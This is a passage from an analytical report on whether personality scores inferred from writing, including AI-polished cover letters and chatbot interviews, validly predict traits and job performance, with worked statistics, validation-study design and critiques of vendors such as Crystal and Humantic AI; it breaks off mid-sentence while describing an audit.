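If the text score for conscientiousness contained only conscientiousness and random error, its correlation with the agreeableness questionnaire would be about 0.30 × 0.20, or 0.06. Here it is 0.26. An employer who used this score to find reliable people would select for agreeableness almost as strongly.

Predicted scores for different traits overlap partly because the same words are cues to several traits. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, measured such cues in 2,348 student essays. Swearing correlated at about −0.1 with both conscientiousness and agreeableness, and at about 0.1 with openness. A model that relies heavily on swearing will therefore tend to give people who swear lower scores for both conscientiousness and agreeableness.

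Park and colleagues judged that their text scores separated the five traits adequately. The PANDORA results are less reassuring. Among Reddit users with both Myers-Briggs and Big Five labels, the declared N/S letter was almost unrelated to extraversion (r = −0.04). But when Gjurković and colleagues predicted the letter from users' comments, the predictions correlated moderately with extraversion. Their N/S classifier had apparently picked up signs of sociability as well as intuition.

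Maharjan and colleagues found a similar problem when they correlated their language-model results with counts of words in different categories. Social words correlated at 0.53 with openness but only 0.41 with extraversion, although sociability is part of the definition of extraversion. The researchers present these correlations as evidence of validity. Better evidence would be that the results correlate with a second measure of the same trait, and less strongly with the other traits.

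### Stability over time

Personality changes slowly, so a person's posts from spring and autumn should produce similar scores. Park and colleagues found that their text scores were stable over six-month intervals. *Latent Human Traits in the Language of Social Media* (2017) applied the same test to a different kind of trait. The researchers looked for factors, or groups of words that vary together in Facebook messages, instead of training a model on questionnaire scores. They built the model on 75% of the messages, then scored users separately for each period in the remaining messages. They expected correlations of at least 0.60 across six months if the factors reflected enduring traits.

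A correlation of 0.60 is respectable for research but low for decisions about individuals. By the median-split formula, about 30% of people would move from high to low or from low to high between the two periods. More text helps if the instability comes from having too little of it. Suppose scores from one month's posts correlate at 0.40 with scores from the next. Rearranging the Spearman–Brown formula gives the number of similar months needed for a reliability of 0.80:

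k = 0.80 × (1 − 0.40) / [0.40 × (1 − 0.80)] = 6

A cover letter can't be extended in this way, so an employer with only one letter from each applicant has to accept the lower reliability.

Stability also doesn't show which characteristic a score measures, since someone's gender, native language and interest in gardening are all likely to be the same six months later. Testing stability is more useful for ruling out temporary mood, which may have affected the Essays corpus because the students filled in the questionnaire after writing. In Sourati and colleagues' analysis, words for negative emotions correlated at 0.19 with neuroticism. To see how much of that correlation comes from mood, a researcher could compare each essay with a questionnaire completed some months later.

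### Age, gender and topic

Demographic characteristics are much easier to predict from writing than personality is. Gjurković's models identified gender from Reddit comments with more than 90% accuracy and predicted age far better than any Big Five trait. A model may therefore learn which groups tend to have a trait more easily than how the trait affects writing. Gjurković gives the example of young people's slang and short sentences, which a model could wrongly treat as signs of low conscientiousness.

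An invented example shows how much accuracy gender alone can produce. Suppose a sample has equal numbers of men and women, and that women average 36 on an agreeableness questionnaire while men average 33, with a standard deviation of 6 within each group. Suppose also that a model identifies everyone's gender correctly but learns nothing else, so it gives every woman 36 and every man 33.

1. The overall average is 34.5. Every text score is 1.5 points from it, so the standard deviation of the text scores is 1.5.
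2. The standard deviation of the questionnaire scores is √(6² + 1.5²), or 6.18.
3. The covariance, which is the top line of the correlation formula divided by the number of people, is 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25.
4. The correlation is 2.25 / (1.5 × 6.18), or 0.24.

With a cutoff of 34.5, about 60% of the women and 40% of the men count as highly agreeable. Labelling all women high and all men low is therefore 60% accurate, about the same as a typical published personality model. A model that used only gender, and identified it correctly 90% of the time, would still reach a correlation of 0.19 and an accuracy of 58%, but it could not distinguish the most agreeable woman in the sample from the least agreeable one.

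The gender gap in agreeableness is smaller in PANDORA, where the average percentile is 44.1 for the 232 women and 38.9 for the 367 men. If percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100, their standard deviation is about 29, and gender would correlate with agreeableness at about 0.09. Gjurković and colleagues' combined model reached a correlation of at least 0.25 for every trait, so gender can't explain most of its success with agreeableness. Other characteristics can add to the correlation. If age correlated with conscientiousness at 0.20, a model whose scores reflected only age and correlated with it at 0.70 would predict conscientiousness with a correlation of 0.14.

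The simplest check is to calculate the correlation separately for men and women, or within narrow age groups. A researcher can also calculate a partial correlation, which removes the straight-line effect of another variable:

partial r = [r(TQ) − r(TG) × r(QG)] / √[(1 − r(TG)²)(1 − r(QG)²)]

Here T is the text score, Q the questionnaire score and G gender. If the text score correlates at 0.30 with the questionnaire score and at 0.60 with gender, and the questionnaire score correlates at 0.24 with gender, the partial correlation is (0.30 − 0.144) / √(0.64 × 0.942), or 0.20. Controlling for gender therefore removes about a third of the original correlation.

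This adjustment can also remove real differences between groups. If women in a population are more agreeable on average, a model that scores them higher is right about the averages. But an employer compares individuals, and a group average can't show which of two women is more agreeable, so the correlation within each group is more relevant for hiring. *Latent Human Traits in the Language of Social Media* includes age and gender as a baseline for predicting several outcomes. A vendor could do the same and report how much its text score adds to that baseline.

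Topic is harder to control for because what people write about partly depends on their personality. In Maharjan and colleagues' study, neuroticism had its strongest correlation, 0.63, with text about politics. Anxious people may be drawn to politics, but many calm people work in it. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking everyone the same question or by comparing only people who post in the same forum. If a correlation falls from 0.30 to 0.10 with these controls, most of it came from people's choice of topic. An employer couldn't learn much from that choice in a cover letter, because the job advertisement largely sets the topic.

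### Transfer to other writing and other people

Researchers trained and tested most of the models in this literature on separate parts of the same corpus. An employer needs them to work on other kinds of writing and other groups of people. *On the Stability of Online Language Features* (2015) addresses part of this problem by comparing word use and inferred traits across Twitter, email, blogs and online discussions. It also examines how much a person's results depend on the amount of text and the period it covers.

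A change of genre can shift scores even when personality doesn't change. The invented word-counting model for Ana subtracted 0.10 points for each percentage point of first-person words and 0.30 for each point of negative-emotion words, and added 0.25 for each point of work words. Suppose a typical applicant uses 6% first-person words, 3% negative-emotion words and 1% work words in posts, but 8%, 0% and 9% in cover letters. The applicant's score would be 2.7 points higher on the cover letter (−0.2 + 0.9 + 2.0).

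The change in score would differ between applicants. Someone who describes three previous jobs would gain more than a school leaver, even if the school leaver is more conscientious. A new cutoff would solve the problem only if everyone's score rose by 2.7, which would leave the ranking the same. To find out whether the scores still rank applicants by conscientiousness, the vendor has to collect cover letters and questionnaire scores from the same people.

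A similar problem arises when a model is used on new populations. People with the same level of a trait should get about the same score whatever group they belong to. If a model has learned from native speakers that spelling mistakes go with carelessness, it will underrate a careful applicant writing in a second language. A multilingual model will score letters in Spanish or Czech, but its results in English don't show that those scores are valid.

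### How much real trait information there is

Text probably contains some information about personality beyond demographics. In the student essays, neurotic writers used more negative emotion words, and extraverts used more positive emotion words and social words. These patterns make psychological sense, and Sourati and colleagues note that earlier studies found them too.

Further support comes from the errors of a gender classifier trained on Reddit comments. Gjurković and colleagues found that it misjudged people with certain combinations of personality traits more often than others. If personality were related to language only through gender, these errors would be equally common at every trait level. But people with those combinations of traits may have written about different topics, so the finding doesn't show that the classifier responded to the traits directly.

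Questionnaires may also be too narrow a standard. *Latent Human Traits in the Language of Social Media* reports that its language-based factors often matched or beat Big Five scores at predicting behavioural and economic outcomes, though not outcomes measured by other questionnaires. Text may therefore contain useful information about people that the Big Five miss. That would be a reason to give the score another name, because a language factor that predicts income isn't necessarily conscientiousness.

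The main argument against using text scores as personality measures is that text is only weakly related to personality. The correlation of 0.19 between negative emotion words and neuroticism is among the stronger ones in the essays, and it accounts for less than 4% of the differences in neuroticism. Models combine many such cues, but even Novikov and colleagues' upper limit of 0.48 leaves 77% of the differences in questionnaire scores unexplained. A correlation of that size is enough to study average differences in large groups, but not to treat one applicant's score as a questionnaire result.

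Gjurković's statement-matching system, SIMPA, makes individual scores easier to check because a reader can see which of a person's statements support each score. It can also leave a trait unscored when it finds too few relevant statements.

### What AI rewriting does to trait information

All of this evidence concerns text that people wrote themselves. Many applicants now ask a language model to polish their letters, which changes some of the words and habits that personality models use. To test this, Sourati and colleagues (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026) had GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 70B rewrite people's texts, using prompts that asked for ordinary improvements such as better grammar or clearer phrasing.

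They first measured writing complexity by averaging five features, including vocabulary richness and the distance between grammatically related words. In 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer science abstracts, rewriting made different people's writing more alike in complexity, significantly reducing the variance of this measure by 21% to 50% depending on the model and dataset.

The second study tested how rewriting an essay affects predictions about its author. The researchers trained classifiers on original student essays to label the writers high or low on each trait. They then tested the classifiers on the original and rewritten versions of essays not used in training. The table shows average macro-F1 scores. The last column gives the share of the classifiers' advantage over the random baseline that disappeared after rewriting.

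| Trait | Original essays | Rewritten essays | Random baseline | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.673 | 0.615 | 0.516 | 37% |
| Conscientiousness | 0.647 | 0.593 | 0.511 | 40% |
| Extraversion | 0.663 | 0.602 | 0.516 | 41% |
| Agreeableness | 0.685 | 0.640 | 0.531 | 29% |
| Neuroticism | 0.618 | 0.556 | 0.501 | 53% |
| Average | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |

A fall from 0.658 to 0.602 is substantial because the classifiers had only a small advantage over the random baseline to begin with. With an even split, macro-F1 is close to accuracy, so the result for conscientiousness is roughly equivalent to a drop in correlation from 0.45 to 0.29. The original figure may be somewhat high because the researchers kept only models that beat the random baseline on the original essays. This favours models that did well on those texts by chance, and may also exaggerate the loss.

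Rewriting the essays made personality prediction less accurate with all three models, but not all of them made the essays more similar in complexity. With the two main prompts, Gemini reduced the variance of complexity by 26% and 41%, whereas GPT-3.5 left it almost unchanged. Rewriting must therefore also have affected other cues. For instance, the correlation between swearing and agreeableness weakened from −0.12 to −0.06 after GPT-3.5 rephrased the essays and to −0.02 after Gemini did.

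Some cues survived rewriting. Negative emotion words correlated with neuroticism at 0.19 before and 0.20 afterwards. Sourati and colleagues also count as lost some cues that hardly changed. The correlation between pronouns and extraversion, for example, fell from 0.064 to 0.055, just enough to lose statistical significance. The classifiers had learned only from original essays, so a model trained on rewritten ones might recover part of the lost accuracy.

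Rewriting also made the classifiers more likely to label writers high in openness and agreeableness and low in extraversion. The average shifts for conscientiousness and neuroticism were negligible. But the average for conscientiousness can stay nearly the same even when individual scores change a great deal, because rises and falls cancel out.

### Newer models and the author's voice

The models in that study are now old, but models from early 2026 change writing in much the same way. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro improve 300 personal stories averaging 244 words. On average, contractions fell by 31%, first-person pronouns by 9% and function words (such as "the" and "of") by 8%, while one measure of vocabulary diversity rose by 53%. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the changes by about a third overall,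 but by only 10% to 15% for pronouns and function words. Many personality models count these words, but van Nuenen didn't test whether the edits affected personality predictions.

An AI writing assistant can hide a writer's identity more thoroughly than their traits. In *The Assistant Erased You* (Malik and Awan, 2026), a program that matched posts to 50 bloggers was right 81.5% of the time, but only 15% of the time after an AI model rewrote the posts for clarity and professionalism. For work emails by 20 people, its accuracy fell from 71% to 19%. An ordinary grammar checker lowered the program's accuracy by only 15 points. The student essays kept about 60% of their personality signal after rewriting, perhaps because what people say reveals some traits even when their style is gone.

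AI assistance can also change what people say. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness. Extensive use of a language model led to nearly 70% more essays that took no side, and heavy users more often said that the result wasn't in their own voice. In a separate test on 86 student essays, language models changed the meaning even when prompted only to correct grammar. Sourati and colleagues found that rewriting mostly preserved meaning, but they measured overall similarity, which can stay high even when a writer's conclusion changes.

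### Polished cover letters and profiles

The immediate problem for an employer is that some applicants use an assistant and others don't. If Ana writes her own letter and Ben has his polished, part of the difference between their scores may come from the software. Ben could also ask the assistant to make him sound organised and dependable. Filtering out polished letters is unlikely to solve this, because heavily rewritten messages may evade AI-text detectors, as Malik and Awan warn. Filtering would also penalise applicants for using a common writing tool.

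A vendor that trained its model on old essays or posts therefore needs new evidence from letters written as people write them now. It could ask a few hundred people to complete a questionnaire, write a cover letter unaided and then polish it with an assistant of their choice. Comparing each version with the questionnaire would show how much trait information remains after polishing, and comparing the two versions would show how much the assistant changes individual scores. If scores for the two versions correlated at 0.50, polishing would move a third of applicants across the median.

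## Testing whether the scores predict job performance

A text score can agree with a personality questionnaire and still be useless for choosing employees. Matšenas and colleagues suggest that chatbot personality profiles like theirs could be used in hiring, but they collected no data on how well anyone worked. Their chatbot's scores correlated moderately with a questionnaire, and participants rated the profiles' accuracy at about 4 out of 5. Agreement with a questionnaire matters to an employer only if the questionnaire predicts job performance and the text score captures the part of the questionnaire that predicts it.

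### How well traits predict performance

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, summarise meta-analyses of the main selection methods, mostly from their 2022 article. The table shows average correlations with overall job performance, corrected for errors in measuring performance. Where they had a sound basis for it, the researchers also corrected for range restriction, the narrower spread of scores among people an employer has already selected. They estimate that the correlation is below the figure in the last column in about a tenth of settings.

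| Method or trait | Average correlation | Lowest tenth of settings |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | Below 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.40 | Below 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.33 | Below 0.21 |
| Conscientiousness, questions about work | 0.25 | Below 0.25 |
| Conscientiousness, all questionnaires | 0.21 | Below 0.02 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | Below −0.01 |
| Extraversion | 0.11 | Below −0.06 |
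| Agreeableness | 0.10 | Below −0.08 |
| Emotional stability (low neuroticism) | 0.09 | Below −0.01 |
| Openness | 0.06 | Below −0.03 |

In a structured interview, every applicant answers the same job-related questions and the interviewer scores the answers by fixed rules. In a work sample, applicants do part of the job. Both methods examine behaviour close to the work, whereas a trait score indicates only indirectly how someone might behave. A text score is even less direct because it estimates the trait from writing.

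Conscientiousness predicts job performance best among the Big Five, but its average correlation with performance is only half that of a structured interview. Personality questionnaires predict performance better when their questions are about behavior at work instead of behavior in general. The improvement is small for conscientiousness, but for emotional stability the correlation rises from 0.09 to 0.23. This suggests that an applicant's answers about work may be more predictive than posts about unrelated topics such as football.

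Many people still quote higher figures. A well-known 1998 review by Schmidt and Hunter gave 0.31 for conscientiousness, 0.51 for structured interviews and 0.54 for work samples. *Comparing chatbots to psychometric tests in hiring* (Dukanovic and Krpan, 2025) gives a validity of 0.67 for psychometric tests, citing a review of 85 years of research.

Most of the dispute between the old and new figures concerns range restriction. Suppose a test correlates at 0.30 with performance among all applicants, and the employer hires the half with the highest scores. The hires' scores have only about 60% of the applicants' standard deviation, and the correlation among them falls to about 0.19. A researcher who has performance data only for the hires can reverse the effect:

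r among applicants = ru / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

where r is the correlation among the hires and u is the applicants' standard deviation divided by the hires' (here 1.66).

The formula is sound, but Sackett and colleagues argue that researchers applied large corrections to the wrong studies. About 80% of the studies in the meta-analyses tested current employees, whom employers had chosen by other means. These employees' scores usually vary nearly as much as applicants' scores, so a large correction makes the test seem to predict job performance better than it does.

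Oh, Le and Roth replied that range restriction can also matter among current employees. Sackett and colleagues agree that it can if the old selection method correlates above about 0.70 with the new test and the employer hired at most one applicant in ten. They consider this implausible for the average study, since different kinds of selection method almost always correlate below 0.50. Their argument seems convincing and also applies to vendors. If a vendor found a correlation of 0.10 among a client's staff and "corrected" it to 0.20, an employer should ask how the vendor knew the applicants' spread of scores.

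Another reply, in Hough and Oswald's *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence*, concerns the match between a predictor and the outcome it should predict. For instance, a conscientiousness score might predict missed deadlines better than it predicts overall performance. A vendor could reasonably test for that, provided it names the outcome before looking at the data.

### From a text score to performance

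A typical text score correlates with self-reported conscientiousness at about 0.30 when researchers test it on new people. Self-reported conscientiousness correlates with performance at about 0.20. If the text score is related to performance only through the trait, the two correlations multiply:

0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06

To see what 0.06 is worth, suppose an employer hires the share p of applicants with the highest scores. If scores and performance follow a bell curve, the hires will on average perform better than the whole group of applicants by

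gain = r × φ(z) / p

standard deviations, where z is the cutoff in standard units and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at that point. For the top 10%, φ(z) / p is 1.75, so the gain is 0.06 × 1.75, or about 0.1 standard deviations. The table compares this with other methods, each used alone to hire the top 10%.

| Method | Correlation with performance | Average gain in standard deviations | Hires who perform above the applicants' median |
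|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Text score for conscientiousness | 0.06 | 0.11 | 54% |
| Conscientiousness questionnaire | 0.21 | 0.37 | 65% |
| Work sample | 0.33 | 0.58 | 73% |
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 0.74 | 79% |

The result also depends on the job. The correlation between conscientiousness and performance ranges from about 0.02 to 0.40 across the middle 80% of settings, so the same multiplication gives results from 0.01 to 0.12.

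The multiplication assumes that, among applicants with the same questionnaire score, those with higher text scores perform no better or worse than the others. This could easily be wrong, because writing also contains evidence of language skills, job knowledge and general ability. Suppose the text score also correlates at 0.30 with cognitive ability, and ability is unrelated to conscientiousness. Sackett and colleagues cite an average correlation of 0.23 between ability and performance in 21st-century studies. Ability would then add 0.30 × 0.23, or 0.07, and bring the total to 0.13. The score would be more useful, but over half of its value would come from roughly measuring ability, and the employer could give applicants a proper ability test instead.

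A direct study could also find less than 0.06, for instance if most of the 0.30 comes from age or gender. The text score may also reflect tidiness when the job depends on responsibility, or it may be higher for people with habits that make them worse at the job, such as giving long-winded answers when they have to deal with customers quickly.

A vendor could skip the trait and train a model directly on employees' performance. Psychologists already do something similar with biographical questionnaires, giving each answer the weight that best predicts performance. Scores weighted this way have an average correlation of 0.38 with performance, compared with 0.22 when experts choose the weights by reasoning. But this approach requires performance data for many employees, and it predicts performance in a particular job rather than producing a personality score.

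### Recruiters' ratings of social media profiles

The most detailed study of social media and later job performance used human judges rather than software. For *Social Media for Selection?* (2016), Van Iddekinge, Lanivich and colleagues saved the Facebook profiles of 416 students who were about to graduate and look for work. They asked 86 recruiters to rate about five profiles each, without seeing a CV. The recruiters rated each student's suitability as an applicant and ten qualities, including dependability, work ethic and intelligence. About a year later, the researchers obtained supervisors' performance ratings for 142 of the students.

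The recruiters' suitability ratings had a correlation of −0.08 with overall performance (95% confidence interval −0.25 to 0.09). The average of the ten quality ratings did no better, at −0.14. Ratings of qualities related to conscientiousness had a correlation of −0.21 with performance, so the students who looked most dependable on Facebook tended to get slightly worse ratings at work. This may be due to chance, since the researchers tested many combinations. The suitability ratings also did not predict who would leave their job.

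The study is too small to distinguish a true correlation of zero from one of 0.06, but its results make a correlation near that of a structured interview very unlikely. Some other measures did predict the performance ratings, with correlations of 0.31 for students' confidence in their own abilities, 0.25 for extraversion and 0.23 for admission test scores. The students' own conscientiousness scores correlated with performance at only −0.02, which shows how far one sample can be from the meta-analytic average.

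Recruiters disagreed about the same profile, which was part of the problem. When a second recruiter rated 90 of the students, the reliability of the suitability ratings was only 0.23. The recruiters' ratings of conscientiousness barely correlated with the students' questionnaire scores (0.08). Van Iddekinge and colleagues also looked at 36 profiles with very low suitability ratings. Nineteen contained swearing, 17 had photos of parties or drinking, and 13 belonged to students who were visibly non-White or had traditionally non-White names.

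Software could remove some of the disagreement by applying the same rules to every profile. But consistent rules don't help much if the profile contains little information about work. Zhang, Van Iddekinge and colleagues (2020) tried to make recruiters' assessments more consistent, for example by training the recruiters, but in a study of 81 people this did not appear to improve predictions of later performance.

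Other studies of human ratings have found similar results. Mönke and Roulin (2024), in *Validity of social media assessments in personnel selection*, reviewed 12 studies in which 536 raters assessed 2,019 people. The ratings agreed adequately with other personality measures, but their correlations with job-related outcomes were small or close to zero. Mönke and Roulin stress that the evidence is scarce, but their findings illustrate how ratings can reflect personality to some extent while barely predicting job-related outcomes.

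LinkedIn profiles have given more mixed results. Roulin and Levashina found in 2019 that ratings of people's profiles predicted whether they got a job and a promotion. That year, Aguado and colleagues also reported that information from LinkedIn predicted employees' productive hours and potential. But Cubrich and colleagues found in 2021 that assessments of LinkedIn profiles had essentially no correlation with performance.

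Getting a job is also different from doing it well. If recruiters hire Ana because they like her profile, the profile will have "predicted" her success even if she turns out to be bad at the job. LinkedIn profiles also list education, experience and skills, which employers can already find in a CV. So a positive result for LinkedIn doesn't show that personality scores from people's writing are useful.

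### Machine scores from interview answers

Interview answers have advantages over posts because everyone answers the same questions, and the questions can be about work. In *How well can an AI chatbot infer personality?*, Fan, Sun and colleagues (2023) had 1,444 students talk to a chatbot for 20 to 30 minutes and complete a 300-item questionnaire. They trained models to predict the questionnaire scores from what the students wrote. In the test sample, the predicted scores correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.48 on average, much higher than is usual for social media posts.

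The same multiplication with 0.48 would give a correlation of about 0.10 with job performance. Fan and colleagues had no data on jobs, but they obtained university grades for 407 students and peer ratings of how well those students had adjusted to college. They describe the relation between the machine scores and these outcomes as low. In some analyses, the machine scores added information to the questionnaire scores, so the chatbot may have collected useful information that the questionnaire missed.

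In *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, Hickman, Bosch and colleagues (2021) studied 1,073 people in three samples who recorded answers in mock job interviews. Software measured their words, the sound of their voices and their facial movements. The researchers trained one set of models on people's own questionnaire answers and another on ratings by observers who had watched the videos.

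The models trained on self-reports agreed poorly with the self-reports of people outside the training data, with an average correlation of about 0.01 for conscientiousness. Those trained on observers' ratings reached a correlation of 0.42 with such ratings for conscientiousness, and agreement remained good when the researchers applied them to people who had answered different interview questions. A model can evidently predict an interviewer's impression from an interview much more easily than it can predict the person's self-description.

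The researchers tested whether the scores predicted anything else by applying the models from two samples to students in another. The two models' conscientiousness scores correlated at 0.11 and 0.04 with the college grades of 161 students, neither clearly different from zero, and at 0.11 and 0.21 with high school grades. In all three samples, the conscientiousness models gave higher scores to people who spoke at greater length and used more long words. The scores that correlated at 0.21 with high school grades also correlated at 0.20 with college admission test scores, so they may have measured verbal ability as much as diligence.

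Dukanovic and Krpan tested a chatbot in a setting closer to real hiring. Their 159 participants in Serbia and Montenegro included both job candidates and professionals who were not applying for jobs. Everyone filled in a questionnaire and answered the chatbot's open questions, one for each facet of each trait. The chatbot's scores agreed reasonably well with the questionnaire for extraversion and conscientiousness but not for the other three traits, and they did not significantly predict real-world outcomes.

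A study of this size could easily miss a weak relation. With outcomes for all 159 people, it would have about a 12% chance of finding a significant result if the true correlation were 0.06, and about a 72% chance if it were 0.20. The result is therefore better evidence against a strong relation than against a weak one.

Some products score job-related competencies instead of personality traits. *Psychometric properties of automated video interview competency assessments* describes models of this kind, designed to work across jobs and employers. Good results for competency scores wouldn't validate a conscientiousness score from the same interview, because the developers trained the models to measure different things.

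None of these studies used software to score applicants' traits from their existing posts and then compared the scores with job performance. Sackett and colleagues report that many readers wanted to see how newer methods, including automated essay scoring, compare with interviews and tests. In 2023 they did not yet have enough validity studies to make that comparison.

### Self-presentation and missing text

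Applicants try to make a good impression in anything they expect an employer to read, and some exaggerate more than others. Suppose text scores have a standard deviation of 6 before any exaggeration, and exaggeration adds an amount with a standard deviation of 4 across applicants. If that amount is unrelated to both the original scores and performance, it multiplies the correlation between scores and performance by 6 / √(6² + 4²), or 0.83. A correlation of 0.06 would fall to 0.05. It would fall further if the least suitable applicants exaggerated most.

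Vendors sometimes argue that text is harder to fake than a questionnaire, and Dukanovic and Krpan's study gives some support for this. They compared job candidates with similar professionals who had no job at stake, and found that the wish to look good affected the chatbot's scores less than the questionnaire's. But the chatbot's scores didn't significantly predict outcomes.

Self-presentation affects old social media posts less, but only until applicants learn that employers read them and start editing. A validation study that used unedited posts would then be a poor guide to how well the scores predict later applicants' job performance. In cover letters, applicants can present themselves favorably from the start, and an AI assistant can write much of the text.

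Many applicants also have little or no public writing. A score from a few short posts may be little better than a random number, as with the shortest interview extracts in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?*, even if the software presents it as equally reliable.

An employer has no good way to compare applicants who have a score with those who don't. Suppose 40 of 100 applicants have no usable posts, and the employer picks the ten highest scorers from the other 60. If the scores have a correlation of 0.06 with job performance, the average gain in performance is 0.09 standard deviations, compared with 0.11 if all 100 applicants had scores. The 40 applicants without usable posts also have no chance of getting the job. Giving them an average score has the same effect, since nobody with an average score reaches the top ten. Asking every applicant the same written questions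 avoids this problem.

### A sound validation study

The most informative study scores real applicants, ignores the scores when hiring, and checks later how well the new employees perform. It would go as follows:

1. The researchers choose one job, or a group of very similar jobs, and decide which outcome the score should predict. They fix the model, the prompt and the rule for missing text, so that nobody can adjust them after seeing the results.
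2. They collect the same kind of text from every applicant that the employer would use in practice, and store the scores where recruiters and managers can't see them.
3. The employer hires people by its usual methods. The researchers record the interview ratings and give applicants a short conscientiousness questionnaire for comparison.
4. After six months or a year, supervisors who don't know the scores rate the new employees' performance. Where possible, two supervisors rate each person, and the researchers also collect objective results.
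5. The researchers calculate the correlation and its confidence interval, check whether the text score adds anything to the interview and questionnaire, and report how many people had no score or left before the ratings.

Ignoring the scores in the third step keeps low scorers in the study. If the employer hired only the top-scoring half, a correlation of 0.10 among applicants would shrink to about 0.06 among the hires. Keeping the scores secret also matters because a manager who knows that Ben is "low in conscientiousness" may notice every deadline he misses.

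The performance measure needs as much care as the text score. Sackett and colleagues cite an average reliability between supervisors of 0.61 for ratings of non-managers and 0.46 for ratings of managers. Objective measures can be more reliable. In a study of supermarket cashiers, items scanned per minute had a reliability of 0.80 for one week and 0.95 for four weeks combined. But scanning speed is only part of a cashier's job, so a reliable measure can still leave out much of the work.

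The number of hires needed depends on the size of the correlation. For an 80% chance of a significant result in a two-sided test at the usual 5% level, the approximate formula is

n = [(1.96 + 0.84) / artanh(r)]² + 3

where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent, which makes the chance variation in a correlation nearly the same at every level. For r = 0.10, artanh(r) is 0.1003, and n comes to 783.

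| True correlation | Hires with performance data |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 85 |
| 0.20 | 194 |
| 0.10 | 783 |
| 0.06 | About 2,180 |

These numbers refer to the correlation with the performance measure the researchers use. If a text score correlates at 0.10 with true performance, and supervisors' ratings have a reliability of 0.60, the expected correlation with the ratings is only 0.077, and the study needs about 1,300 hires. The study also has to start with more people than it needs at the end. Van Iddekinge and colleagues obtained ratings for only 34% of their students, and at that rate a researcher would have to start with about 2,300 people to finish with 783.

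An employer that hires 40 people a year for a job would need almost 20 years to reach 783 hires. A vendor with many clients could get there much sooner by combining their data. It should calculate the correlation separately for each employer before averaging, because employers differ in their applicants and their standards. If one company attracts better writers and its supervisors also give higher ratings, pooling its data with another company's could produce a correlation that exists at neither.

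Testing current employees is quicker, since their performance is already known. But they aren't competing for a job, so they may write more candidly than applicants, and the employer has already turned away or dismissed some of the people who would have performed badly. Sackett and colleagues suggest giving the same measure to a group of applicants, without using the scores to hire, to find out how much the spread of scores differs between the two groups. A study of current staff is a useful first test, but it doesn't show how well the scores predict performance for applicants.

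Even if a study shows that the text score predicts job performance, the score may add too little to be worth using. Suppose the researchers find a correlation of 0.10 between the score and performance among 783 hires. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.17, so the relation is probably real. If the employer already uses a structured interview whose ratings have a correlation of 0.42 with performance, and the text score is unrelated to those ratings, the best combination of the two has a correlation of √(0.42² + 0.10²), or 0.43. Hiring the top 10% on the combination instead of the interview alone would raise average performance by about 0.02 standard deviations.

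## Checking a tool sold to employers

Few employers can wait for hundreds of hires to find out whether a score predicts performance. But they can check a lot before buying, because some of the worst faults in commercial tools show up when someone submits the same CV twice or compares two figures on the vendor's website.

### What vendors have sold

IBM offered one of the best-known services, Watson Personality Insights, which estimated traits from a person's writing. According to IBM's documentation page *Class PersonalityInsightsV3*, the company closed the service to new users in December 2020 and set a date a year later for deleting what remained, with no direct replacement. Jones (2020) asked about the closure on an IBM forum, in *Watson PI Deprecated*. Sean Sodha replied for IBM that the service had been "frozen" for several years, but he did not mention accuracy.

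Crystal still sells predictions based on DISC, a scheme with four traits: dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness. DISC's conscientiousness scale differs from the Big Five scale of the same name. Crystal's *Personality API methodology* describes software that combines public information, such as job titles and skills, with a database of personality test results. Crystal puts its accuracy at about 85%, "self and peer-reported", and at about 95% once the person has taken Crystal's own assessment. The second figure is little evidence of predictive accuracy, since the person has already answered the assessment's questions.

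Crystal also publishes some of the signals behind its predictions. "Nanny" counts 12.76 towards steadiness, and "president" counts 13.14 towards dominance. Crystal gives no units and calls these figures correlations, although a correlation coefficient can't exceed 1. Publicists and people who list "import/export" as a skill both get exactly 28.97 for conscientiousness, which may mean that each figure comes from very few people. Even if the signals are sound, they mostly describe average differences between occupations, so they can't do much to help a hospital choose among thirty nurses.

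Crystal's hiring product seems to depend less on prediction than it once did. An older Crystal page offered recruiters "one-click" DISC predictions for finding candidates. Crystal's *Prepare for every candidate conversation* now describes a service, from $49 a month, in which candidates complete an assessment and the software writes an interview guide. But a Crystal help page also describes a Job Fit Score, which compares candidates with an ideal profile that the software predicts from the job description, and Crystal's *Elevate talent acquisition with personality data* advertises role compatibility "in a matter of seconds". An employer should ask whether a score comes from the candidate's answers or from a LinkedIn profile.

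Humantic AI now sells mainly to sales teams, but in July 2026 it still listed recruiting among its uses. In its product walkthrough, it claims more than 85% accuracy and cites a study of 120 people in which its predictions on 16 factors had an average correlation of 0.71 with observed behaviour. These claims are hard to reconcile, because by the median-split formula a correlation of 0.71 gives 75% accuracy, and 85% would need a correlation of 0.89. A correlation of 0.71 is also higher than the agreement between people and their peers on any Big Five trait in Soto and John's study. That is possible, but the company doesn't explain in the walkthrough who observed the behaviour or whether they had already seen the predictions.

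People are poor judges of whether a personality prediction about them is accurate, so it matters who does the judging. In 2021 Crystal claimed 80% accuracy, based partly on users' ratings and endorsements of their profiles. In a study published in 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students the same personality description, and they rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5 on average. A vendor could therefore get high ratings by sending every user the same flattering description.

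### The audit of Humantic AI and Crystal

Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) ran the most thorough independent test of these products, reported in *Resume Format, LinkedIn URLs and Other Unexpected Influences on AI Personality Prediction*. They checked whether the scores stayed the same when nothing relevant to personality had changed, which tests reliability but not validity.

The researchers recruited 94 people aged 21 to 40. Of these, 89 supplied a CV, 92 a LinkedIn profile and 32 a Twitter account. Between November 2020 and September 2021 the researchers bought ordinary subscriptions, for about $3,000 in all, and ran the material through both services. Each test compared two sets of scores for the same people:

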